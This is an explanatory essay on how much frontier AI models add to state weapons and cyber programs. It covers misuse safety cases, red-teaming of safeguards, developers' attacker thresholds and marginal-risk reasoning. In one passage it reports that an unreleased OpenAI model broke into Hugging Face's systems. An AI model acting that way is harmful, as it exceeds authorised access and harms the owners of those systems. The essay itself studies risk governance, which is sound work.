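# How Much a Frontier AI Model Adds to State Weapons and Cyber Programs That Have Alternatives

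## What does it mean to leave states out of a misuse safety argument?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Some people will try to do serious harm with such models, for instance by asking for help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a power company's network. As safeguards, developers train the models to refuse, filter conversations, and close the accounts of users who break the rules. They also publish arguments that these safeguards are good enough. These arguments often cover only some of the possible attackers, such as lone extremists and small criminal groups, and leave out government weapons laboratories and intelligence services.

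The usual defence of leaving states out is that they don't need the model. They have their own scientists and hackers, they can run their own AI models or ones that anyone can download, and some could steal a developer's model. If that is right, one company's model adds little to what a state can already do, and little harm results if a safeguard fails against a state. The defence may well hold for only some states.

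### How a safety case depends on the attacker

A misuse safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that people will not use a model to cause serious harm. Aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. For AI they are still partly a goal, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes them as an "aspirational north star".

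The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, helped write an example of a misuse safety argument. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes what a hypothetical developer who wants to release an AI assistant would have to show. The developer starts with red-teaming, which means paying people to attack the safeguards and recording how much effort it takes to get past them. Testing everything at once is often impractical, according to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, so the developer tests the parts separately and combines the results into one estimate of how much the safeguards slow bad actors down.

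In the example, the developer then puts that estimate into an "uplift model". Uplift is how much using an AI model increases an actor's ability to do harm. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which describes real cases of abuse, defines it slightly differently, as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. The uplift model is a calculation that combines the red team's estimate with tests of what the AI can do and a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about who would attack and how. It produces an estimate of risk, which the developer compares with a level fixed beforehand. After release, people find new ways around the safeguards and more people try, so the developer keeps measuring, perhaps by paying a bounty for reports of new methods. If the estimate climbs too high, the developer tightens the safeguards or changes the deployment.

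The red team measures effort, and effort deters some people much more than others. Suppose, for illustration, that getting one useful answer from the assistant takes forty hours of skilled work. An amateur with a job would need weeks of evenings, with no guarantee of success, and many would give up. Ten salaried specialists could do the same work in half a day. The same measurement can therefore support a strong claim about amateurs but almost no claim about the specialists' employer. This is why a safety case has to specify an attacker class, meaning a group of possible attackers with roughly similar skills and resources, even if it doesn't use that term.

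A bare formula makes the point more exact. The harm that a model adds is the sum, over all attacker classes, of

N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

where N is the number of attempts by that class, p₁ the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model, p₀ the chance that it succeeds without it, and H the harm from a success. (A model could also tempt more people to try, or make a success worse; the formula ignores both.) Safeguards work by pushing p₁ back down towards p₀. A developer who leaves states out drops their term from the sum and makes no claim about its size. States are then an excluded attacker. Their term does not become zero, though. Whatever harm it stands for stays in the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards.

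### Who the attacker is in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changes the attacker considered in its misuse safety argument as its models become more capable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) lists capability thresholds in a table and gives the argument that a frontier developer should be able to make for each one.

The lowest weapons threshold concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. A developer should then argue that neither access to the product nor theft of the model's weights would significantly raise the odds of a catastrophe caused by "individual users and relatively small teams". (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained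 model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards.) Anthropic leaves states out simply by not mentioning them, which is how exclusion usually works in practice. "Relatively small" describes a team's size and not who pays it, so the wording could cover four people in a defence ministry's laboratory. Anthropic presumably doesn't have them in mind, since the threshold is about people with basic training.

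At the novel-weapons threshold, where a model could stand in for scarce world-leading specialists, the argument has to show that "threat actors" in general, even well-resourced and well-staffed ones, are unlikely to get around the safeguards reliably. In a footnote, Anthropic gives the example of a program with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international universities. Anthropic doesn't use the word "state" here either, but many governments could put such a team together more easily than a terrorist group could.

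States appear by name only at the automated-research threshold. A model crosses it when it can replace, or dramatically speed up, the work of large top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could upset international security. The argument must then hold for every user and team of users, "including those backed by top-tier states". Anthropic lists weapons development among these fields, along with energy, robotics and AI itself, but it currently tests only for the automation of AI research. A model that greatly sped up a state's missile design but not AI research would not meet that test.

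It would be easy to read all this as a promise by Anthropic to stop top-tier states once its models are capable enough. It isn't one. These arguments stand in a column of recommendations for the whole industry, and a separate column holds what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The two drift apart as the attacker gets stronger:

- For known weapons, Anthropic will keep or improve its existing protections. It expects to meet the industry standard continuously, though it gives no guarantee.
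- For novel weapons, it will extend protections at least as strong to more uses of the model, and it will pass policy recommendations on the most worrying threats to policymakers. It does not add that it expects to meet the recommended standard.
- For automated research, it will pay for ambitious security research aimed at "the world's best-resourced attackers". It expects to lead the industry broadly, and again it guarantees no particular level of safety.

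Anthropic used to promise more. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. It will now hold itself to a stricter standard only if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then require a strong argument along the lines of its industry recommendations, whose standard includes top-tier states, and delay its own work as needed.

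Anthropic has also committed to publishing regular Risk Reports, in which it must assess the "leftover risk" from each type of threat after its protections. In principle, that assessment should include the risk from any state program that the known-weapons argument doesn't cover.

### Which attackers other developers name

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way. OpenAI was still applying the old one on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyber capability. No replacement seems to have appeared since. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European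 Union.

The other two policies are version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, both from April 2026.

| Developer | Attackers named for chemical and biological weapons | Attackers named for cyber operations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Individuals and small teams; for novel weapons, threat actors including well-resourced ones | No cyber threshold |
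| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background; for novel weapons, experts | Small organizations, in the *Frontier Governance Framework* only |
| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | None in the threshold itself |
| Meta | Small cells of low or moderate skill; well-resourced, high-skilled groups; for novel biological weapons, groups with extensive resources | None in the scenarios |

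Among these companies, Meta is the most open about governments. Its staff considered both state and non-state actors when drawing up their scenarios, and two of the three outcomes they want to prevent in chemistry and biology involve high-skilled groups. OpenAI, by contrast, describes the harm at its lower weapons threshold as more frequent terror attacks by non-state actors. In the legal framework, OpenAI places a model that gives experts minor uplift, or lowers barriers for them, in the lowest of three risk tiers, and experts at state laboratories fit that description.

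Google DeepMind comes closest to giving a reason for leaving states out. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that is very good at cyberattacks, but it recommends only moderate protection for the model's weights because defenders can adapt and stronger security would slow innovation. This is a judgment about whether stronger security is worth its drawbacks, and Google DeepMind does not claim there that states would gain little from the model.

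None of the four companies has a separate threshold for conventional weapons such as missiles or drones, although states are the main builders of these. OpenAI also moved nuclear weapons from its main list to a research list in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study their development without classified information.

### Three tiers of state program

State programs differ widely in ways that affect how useful an AI model would be to them. A large intelligence agency with decades of experience, for example, has little in common with a poor country's first attempt at a cyber unit. It helps to sort state programs into three rough tiers. Top-tier programs have world-class staff and tools. Mid-tier programs have money and trained staff but lack some key expertise. Low-capability programs have little money and few trained staff.

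The tiers apply to programs, not countries, since the same government can run an excellent hacking operation and a weak biological laboratory. They matter because a model helps most where it relieves a program's bottleneck. Expert advice helps a program less if it already employs the world's best people in the subject than if it has been unable to hire anyone. But a program with no laboratory and no trained staff may be unable to use the advice at all.

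The developers' categories fit states badly. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team, which has millions of dollars and recent PhDs but lacks the rare specialist, is a fair description of a mid-tier state program. Google DeepMind's "low to medium resourced actors" could include a low-capability program and perhaps some mid-tier ones. The conclusion that these policies leave out "states" therefore applies mostly to top-tier programs.

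### "Cannot stop" and "gains little"

People give two different reasons for leaving states out, often together. The first is that safeguards cannot stop a state, because it has skilled people, patience, and many ways to hide who is asking. In the formula, this means that safeguards fail to lower p₁ for this attacker. The second is that a state gains little from the model anyway, which means that p₁ is not far above p₀ even without safeguards.

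Whether safeguards can stop a skilled attacker and whether a state gains much from a model are questions that need different evidence. Red-teaming helps answer the first, though the answer is a matter of degree, since a safeguard that fails to block an attacker may still slow them down. The second requires evidence about the people the state employs and its other sources of the same help. These sources, called its alternative access, include its own experts, domestically built models, stolen weights, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Marginal uplift is what one developer's model adds beyond all of them.

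The practical consequences differ even more. If a state gains little from the model, its share of the residual risk is small and the developer can reasonably leave it out. If a state gains a lot and safeguards cannot stop it, its share is large, and the weakness of the safeguards is a reason to think harder about whether to release the model, and to whom. So weak safeguards can explain why a developer makes no claim about states in its safety case, but they cannot show that the omission is harmless. Only the claim that states gain little could show that, and it can be true or false however well the safeguards work.

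AISI mentions "inability" safety cases, in which a developer argues that a model's capabilities pose no unacceptable risk even without safeguards. The claim that states gain little is an inability argument about one class of attacker. A developer who relies on it is therefore making two arguments, that safeguards hold back individuals and that states would gain little even if the safeguards failed. Usually only the argument about individuals comes with published tests.

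OpenAI and Meta already use similar reasoning to choose which dangers to track. Both require a harm to be "net new", meaning that without frontier AI it could not happen at that scale, at that cost, or through that particular actor. By this standard, a weapon that a rich state has known how to make for decades is not net new for that state, but it would be for a poorer neighbour that has tried and failed to make it.

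## How does the argument that states gain little work?

People who say that a state "doesn't need the model" are making several claims at once. Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The state has alternatives to the developer's model, such as its own experts, a domestic model or an open-weight one.
2. The best of these alternatives is as good as the developer's model at the task that matters.
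3. The state would have that alternative whatever the developer did.
4. The harm that a state can do depends on the best tool it has, not on the total amount of help it gets.
5. So the developer's model adds almost nothing to the harm that the state can do.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. The first proves little by itself, though it is tempting to stop there. It is nearly always true, because even a poor country has a university chemistry department and a search engine.

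The comparison is much harder to pass because the domestic model must match the developer's "at the task that matters." *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) splits a cyberattack into seven steps, from scouting the target to the final theft or sabotage, and assesses what AI adds at each one. A domestic model might match the developer's at scouting but lag far behind at finding unknown flaws in software. If finding flaws is the hacking unit's bottleneck, being equally good at scouting doesn't make the domestic model an adequate substitute. Similar scores on a general benchmark don't establish that the two models match at the bottleneck.

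Premise 3 excludes alternatives that the state has only because of the developer. If a state's best model is a stolen copy of the developer's model, or was distilled from it, meaning trained on the stronger model's outputs, the developer can't say that the state would have had the same help anyway.

Premise 4 holds for some kinds of help but not others. A driver who already has a map gains nothing from a second copy, but a haulage firm with one lorry can move twice as much if it gets another. An AI model can help in either way, as a source of information or as extra capacity to do work.

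A state can also gain little from a model because its weapons program lacks materials rather than knowledge. Anthropic explains in its February 2026 Risk Report that it concentrates on chemical and biological weapons because knowledge can speed up work on them a great deal, whereas nuclear and radiological programs depend more on obtaining materials. A state without enriched uranium may gain little from a model's expert advice even if it has no other source of advice. This is separate from the argument about alternatives and requires evidence about materials rather than rival models.

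### Who has made the argument

No developer seems to have published all four premises as an argument about states. The general principle behind them is in print, along with a few statements that come close to the full argument.

The first step of the argument is to compare a model with what people could already do without it, a principle known as marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open-weight models as the extra risk of misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already create. It reports that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed this risk. It also recommends specifying the attacker, since a state-sponsored group has different resources from an individual. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends that policymakers think in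 terms of marginal risk. Both works support making this comparison, but neither claims that states gain little.

Anthropic has published the closest version of this argument, though it concerns rival companies rather than states' own means. Its current policy describes a "marginal risk analysis", in which Anthropic would argue that the risks from its systems are "relatively lower" in light of those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" expresses all of premise 3. Anthropic is somewhat wary of this reasoning and requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the Risk Report if the reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. It also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its share of the total is small.

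*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) quotes a version of Anthropic's policy in which the company expected AI to "first elevate this risk from use by non-state attackers". That prediction is about who would gain first and doesn't settle how much states would gain later. In March 2025, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons, so by then it thought some states might gain a lot.

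Anthropic has since gone further. In June 2026 it judged that its Mythos 5 model fell short of the novel-weapons threshold, but that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) said that the Fable 5 model could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If that holds for a state weapons program, premise 2 is false for that program. The sentence doesn't specify what kind of actor it means, and Anthropic had a reason to stress the danger because it was explaining to frustrated customers why the model blocked so many biology questions. Still, a developer that says this about its model can't assume, without further evidence, that every state has something just as good.

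### Putting a number on marginal uplift

Marginal uplift is a difference between two chances of success:

marginal uplift = P(success with alternatives and the model) − P(success with alternatives alone)

The harm that the model adds is then the sum, over all state programs, of

marginal uplift × probability of use × severity

This formula changes the earlier one for attacker classes in two ways. The starting point now explicitly includes everything else the program has, and the chance that a state uses a weapon has its own term, because states build many weapons they never use. Anthropic's February report breaks down the danger from novel weapons similarly: someone must make a well-resourced attempt, the attempt must succeed, and the weapon must then be released, on purpose or by accident. "Use" should therefore cover a laboratory leak as well as an attack.

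Marginal uplift is a difference, but developers often report it as a ratio. Anthropic describes a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, which Anthropic reports as an uplift of 2.53 times. The scores measure the quality of a plan, and every participant made critical errors. A program could produce a much better plan and still have almost no chance of building a working weapon. Nobody has a reliable way to convert such scores into the probabilities in the formula, so the formula is more useful for checking an argument than for calculating a death toll.

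### An invented example

Suppose three state programs are each trying to build a weapon that would kill a million people. Each has a 1% chance of using the weapon if it succeeds. All the numbers here are invented.

| Program | Chance of success without the model | Chance of success with it | Marginal uplift | Added expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Mid-tier | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 1,500 |
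| Low-capability | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 200 |

For the top-tier program, the calculation is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100 added deaths. The program was likely to succeed anyway, so the model can't add much. The mid-tier program has a lot of room to improve and enough staff and equipment to use the help, and it accounts for 1,500 of the 1,800 added deaths. A developer who looked only at the top-tier program and excluded all states on that basis would have missed most of the harm. The example doesn't show whether real mid-tier programs gain this much, which would take evidence to establish.

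The relative increase in a program's chance of success is a misleading measure of the harm the model adds. The model doubles the low-capability program's chance of success and raises the mid-tier program's by only half, but it adds far more expected deaths in the mid-tier case.

The top-tier program is also by far the most dangerous of the three, with or without AI. Its expected toll without the model is 0.90 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 9,000 deaths. Those deaths are a good reason for arms control, but the developer's model doesn't cause them. The argument that states gain little is right that the model doesn't necessarily make a dangerous attacker more dangerous.

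If the top-tier program's weapon were ten times deadlier and nothing else changed, the uplift would still be one percentage point, but the added expected deaths would rise from 100 to 1,000, five times the low-capability program's figure. A tenfold rise in the chance of use would have the same effect. The argument is about uplift, and a small uplift means a small risk only if the probability of use and the severity are not too large. The programs with the least to gain may well have the deadliest weapons, since they have the best staff. Anthropic reasons similarly about biological attacks by individuals and small groups, where it thinks that even a "relatively modest (but nontrivial)" increase in risk should be a high priority.

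A small uplift is also very hard to measure. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a trial would need about 13,500 attempts with the model and as many without it to detect a rise from 0.90 to 0.91. Detecting the mid-tier program's rise would take about 160 of each. No one will run 13,500 attempts with weapons experts, so a study that finds no measurable benefit for them can't exclude the one-percentage-point rise that led to 1,000 deaths in the example.

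Like the earlier formula, this one leaves out any help the model gives in making a weapon deadlier. Suppose the top-tier program's chance of success stays at 0.90, but the model helps its scientists make the original weapon 10% deadlier. The marginal uplift, as defined, is zero, but the added expected deaths are 0.90 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 900, nine times as many as in the table. A fuller formula would multiply success, use and severity together with the model, then subtract the same product without it.

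### When a second tool adds something

In economics, two goods are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. Under premise 4, the developer's model and the state's alternatives are substitutes. This fits best when a program needs one good answer, such as why a particular test keeps failing. Once the state's own expert or model has found the cause, getting the same answer from the developer's model adds nothing.

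Even if a state's own model scores as well on average as the developer's, the state gains little from the developer's model only if the two are good at the same things. Suppose each model solves 80% of the technical problems that a program runs into. If both fail on the same 20%, the developer's model adds nothing. If their failures are unrelated, both fail on only 4% of problems, so the program can now solve 96%, as long as its staff can tell a right answer from a wrong one. That is a gain of 16 percentage points from a model no better than the one the state already had.

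The premise is weakest where the model serves as labour. Karnofsky suggests thinking about a model with a human expert's skills that people could copy, run at scale and give to many users. A hacking unit that wants to search thousands of programs for flaws could use as many of these workers as it can get. If its own model checks 1,000 programs a month, an equally good one might check another 1,000, even though the unit's best tool is no better than before.

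The value of the extra labour depends on what else is scarce. A commercial model comes with access to the developer's computer chips, whereas a state that downloads an open-weight model has to find chips to run it on. If chips are scarce, the commercial model provides additional labour. If the state can rent as many chips as it likes, it could run more copies of the open-weight model, and the commercial model would add little, though it might be cheaper. If the unit's staff can use only ten new flaws a month, the second thousand programs may not matter whether or not chips are scarce.

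Some of a state's resources complement a model, making it more useful. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous in cyber operations. They point out that tests used to support this argument may underestimate what a nation state could do with the model, because the state may have better data than the testers, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities, and could train the model further on it. Skilled staff can also be complements, because they ask better questions, notice mistakes and can carry out the advice. The same experts who count as an alternative in premise 1 may therefore increase what the program gets from the model. Which effect is larger probably varies from task to task.

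### Speed, cost, secrecy and scale

Goemans and colleagues say a model gives uplift if it lets an attacker perform as well as a more skilled class of attacker, for example if someone with no security training can work like an apprentice. This test is sensible for amateurs, but no class ranks above the best-equipped states, so by this definition a model could not uplift them, however useful they found it. Goemans and colleagues recognise that the definition is too narrow and call for a fuller one that also counts larger or more frequent attacks.

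A single probability of success can hide gains in the same way.

A model can speed up a weapons program without making it more likely to succeed. Suppose a missile program has a 90% chance of eventually succeeding with or without AI, but a model cuts the likely time from ten years to six. The state's neighbours then have four fewer years to prepare, even though the marginal uplift is zero if we measure only the chance of eventual success. Anthropic describes the danger from existing state weapons programs as something that frontier models could "accelerate", not as states achieving what they otherwise never could.

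The early Anthropic policy that Karnofsky quotes lists "lowering costs" as one way a model could raise the risk of catastrophe, alongside spreading capabilities and enabling new methods of attack. A rich state may barely notice the saving, but the price may determine whether a poorer state starts a program at all. The formula leaves out this effect.

**Secrecy.** Hiring foreign weapons scientists is slow and attracts attention. Karnofsky thinks that for a secret project, working with AI "could be easier and less risky than recruiting top-tier humans". This may not favour the developer's model, because a commercial service leaves a record of the program's questions with a company that might be in a hostile country. Kapoor and colleagues note that users can run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending data to its developer. A state that cares most about secrecy therefore has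 a reason to prefer an open-weight model even if it is somewhat worse, which supports the argument that the developer's model adds little.

A model can increase harm through scale even if it makes no single attack more likely to succeed. Suppose a hacking unit breaks into 95% of the targets it attacks, and a model lets it attack 200 targets a year instead of 20 at the same success rate. It would then break into 190 targets a year instead of 19. Karnofsky adds that a large enough supply of valuable new vulnerabilities could overwhelm defenders, who need time to write and install fixes. Harm could then grow faster than the number of attacks.

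A more careful definition of success can capture most of these gains. In the invented missile program, if success means a working missile within eight years, the chance might rise from 0.30 to 0.80, making the uplift 0.50 instead of zero. A developer can also specify a budget, a chance of staying undetected or a number of targets per year. Each choice changes the result, so a claim that a state gains little is incomplete without the state's goal, deadline and scale.

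## Gain compared with what, and does it matter that others would help anyway?

Uplift is the difference between the situation with the model and a baseline without it. Developers and researchers use at least five baselines, and the same model's uplift can be large against one and zero against another.

### One model, five answers

In an example with invented numbers, a state hacking unit searches widely used software for unknown flaws and always uses the best tool it can get. With one developer's new model, it finds 50 flaws a year.

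| Baseline | Flaws found per year without the model | Uplift from the model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI and no web search | 10 | 40 |
| Web search | 12 | 38 |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 14 | 36 |
| Other developers' models available today | 45 | 5 |
| Models that would exist if this developer had held back | 50 | 0 |

The last row depends on an assumption about what would have happened if the developer had held back. Perhaps a rival would have won its customers, spent their money on a bigger training run, and had an equally good model by now. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and a different assumption gives a different number. If rivals built their models partly by distilling this developer's earlier ones, holding back would have left the unit with a worse model than it can get today. If that model would find 30 flaws, the uplift is 20.

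People use the term "marginal risk" for several of these rows. Guo and colleagues define the marginal risk of AI in cybersecurity against "traditional attack methods", which puts their definition near the top of the table. Kapoor and colleagues' baseline includes closed AI models as well as web search. In the invented case, one careful researcher could report a marginal uplift of 38 and another could report 5, and both would be right.

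The upper rows show how much AI has changed what the unit can do, while the last row shows how much this developer's decision changed it. The argument about states depends on the last row, because it holds only if the state would have the same help whatever the developer does. Published trials mostly compare AI with web search. Anthropic's weapon-planning trial, for example, used the internet alone as its baseline, so it can't show what the model adds for a state that already has another good model.

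### Baselines that stay still

Two developers use a fixed year as the baseline for the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningfully more help with known biological or chemical threats than unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, would. OpenAI's later legal framework uses two baselines. A model that offers minimal advantage over search engines or public information belongs in the lowest tier, and the 2021 comparison defines the middle tier.

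Anthropic uses 2023 as the baseline for its novel-weapons threshold. A model reaches the threshold when it can replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps hundreds, whom a team would "otherwise" have to recruit. A footnote to "otherwise" gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Suppose a state weapons program already runs an open-weight model that can replace a specialist it lacks. A new Anthropic model with the same ability might add nothing to that program, but it would still cross the threshold, because no model from 2023, the baseline year, could replace that specialist. With a fixed baseline, a developer can't call a dangerous ability harmless merely because it has become common.

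A fixed baseline does become less useful for individual decisions over time. By 2030, knowing that a model beats the tools of 2021 will be almost no help in judging whether withholding it would hinder anyone. Testing against that baseline will probably also get harder, since volunteers will have spent years learning from AI and search engines now put AI-written answers above their results.

### Where rivals' models come back in

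After a model crosses a threshold, its developer still has to decide whether to go ahead. Most of the big developers let themselves consider what rivals have already released when they make that decision, but their conditions for doing so differ greatly.

Anthropic sets the most procedural requirements for marginal risk arguments. It must make extra disclosures if it has concluded that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry and it defends going ahead partly by a marginal risk analysis. It must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, and explain how far the comparison influenced its assessment. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and push for regulation.

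The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have a say only if the comparison played a "major role" in the decision. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, can approve it themselves. Disclosure is required if the decision rests even "partly" on the comparison, so there is some room to argue about which rule applies.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defines two quantities that the company promises to compare. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would create if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. That February, Anthropic rated the risk as low or very low in every category it prioritises, so it had little need to argue that its systems add little to the risk from others. But its rating for novel weapons was low "with substantial uncertainty",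 and it may need that argument more since its June judgment of Mythos 5.

OpenAI has a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with "High" or "Critical" capability and without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must admit it publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause drew criticism when it appeared, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI could also relax its safeguards less conspicuously, because the internal committee that judges whether they are sufficient always considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", and the clause's conditions don't obviously apply to that judgment.

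Google DeepMind treats rivals' models as one consideration among several. It reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". In that passage, it does not require that its own protections stay better than theirs or that it disclose its reliance on the comparison. For the security of model weights, one way to justify a level of protection is to match what others apply to similar models.

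The first version of Meta's framework, from 2025, put this comparison into its thresholds. A model reached the highest risk level if it would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's threat scenarios. Under a strict reading, two equally dangerous models would both fall short of that level, since neither is unique. But Meta's "net new" criterion uses a no-AI baseline, which suggests a less strict reading. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired OpenAI's own criteria, including "net new."

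By contrast, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires each signatory to justify the risk from its own model as acceptable. A signatory can do less testing if it compares the new model with a "safe reference model", but the new model must score no higher on the relevant capability tests, and the company must know the reference model well enough to judge it. In practice, the reference will usually be one of the company's own models, and a careless rival's model won't qualify.

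### How risk can grow without anyone adding much

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that comparing a new model with others on the market can be useful but should not be the only comparison. They warn that, with investment rising and more models coming out each year, using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk". They call this "a slippery slope", though "ratchet" may be a better word, since each release raises the baseline and nothing lowers it.

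The hacking unit shows how a ratchet works. In 2023, its best AI tool finds 14 flaws a year. Developers then take turns releasing models, each of which finds four more flaws a year than the best one before it. They all treat an uplift as substantial enough to worry about only if it exceeds five flaws a year, so every release is within the limit. After nine releases, the unit finds 14 + 9 × 4 = 50 flaws a year. If the developers had measured against the 2023 tool instead, the second release would already have exceeded the limit, with an uplift of eight flaws a year.

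In this example risk grows by equal steps. It would grow exponentially if the rule allowed a percentage increase each time. Raman and colleagues give a 10% rise on a single measure, such as accuracy, as an example of a change that an evaluator could detect but that isn't significant. Ten such rises would multiply the measure by 2.6. The researchers offer no data showing that real releases have followed either pattern, so the ratchet is only a possible way for risk to grow.

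They don't want to forbid every detectable increase either, since that would punish developers for measuring carefully. They propose that a small increase should lead to deeper testing, and that thresholds should include a safety margin. They are strictest about open-weight models, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so any capability those weights add remains available.

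Safeguards can weaken in the same way. If a careless company released a powerful model with almost no protection, OpenAI's clause would let OpenAI lower its own safeguards until they were only slightly better, provided it judged the extra harm to be small. A third developer could then cite two poorly protected models, instead of one, as a reason to lower its own safeguards.

The individual claims are still true, because each of the nine developers added only four flaws. But a regulator who approves releases on that basis never has to account for the other 32 flaws.

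### Does holding back just help the careless?

Developers reply that refusing to take part may make things worse. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but no one gains by holding back alone. It argues that a careful company that paused alone would let the least careful set the pace and would lose its own ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this "has not yet arisen", but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for. Google DeepMind similarly says that some of its own protections will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar ones.

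The strength of the reply depends on how quickly rivals would catch up. Suppose the leading model would help a hacking unit find 50 flaws a year, while the best rival model finds 20 and needs six months to match it. If the leading developer withholds its model for those six months, the unit finds about 15 fewer flaws, and defenders have half a year to repair software. If the rival is only a week behind, withholding the model for that week reduces the total by less than one flaw. A developer who says that restraint is pointless is therefore claiming that its lead is short, which outsiders can partly check by testing rivals' released models.

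The reply also fits some decisions better than others. A company that stops training new models may well lose its lead, while one that keeps a filter on biology questions makes its product somewhat less convenient and perhaps loses some customers, which is much less serious. OpenAI's clause is about lowering safeguards, and the danger of losing the race is a much weaker reason to do that than to keep building models.

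Companies sometimes hold back alone, at least briefly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some reinforcement-learning training, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold. OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of cyber capability, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two weeks is too short to show who would take the lead during a long pause.

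One response is to make restraint conditional on what others do. Anthropic promises that if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall protection and delay its own work until it can. If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. These promises leave a gap where the problem is worst, because if four competitors are careful and a fifth isn't, the first promise doesn't bind Anthropic.

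Governments could close the gap by binding the fifth company as well. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers and for government measures that change developers' incentives and help with monitoring. OpenAI had not yet published its detailed proposals for slowing the frontier when it wrote this.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers have long debated this excuse. The classic paper is Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). One of its examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons and says that somebody else would do the work anyway.

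Glover separates that excuse from a second one, that my contribution is too small to matter. He answers the second with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are sitting down to lunch. Each bandit steals one villager's lunch, and so plainly harms someone. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but all the bowls end up empty. Glover concludes that when it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act counts as a hundredth of that harm.

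This deals with the ratchet quite well. If nine developers each add four flaws, each is responsible for a ninth of the 36, even if four seemed a small number at the time.

Adding up small shares doesn't deal so easily with the weapons scientist, because there is no small share to add up if a replacement would do exactly the same work. Glover looks for a difference in the side effects, such as how one person's choice influences what others are prepared to do.

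In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considers the harder case, in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. He argues that an act that harms no one by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To avoid blaming bystanders, he includes only the acts of the smallest group whose members could have spared the victim by all acting differently.

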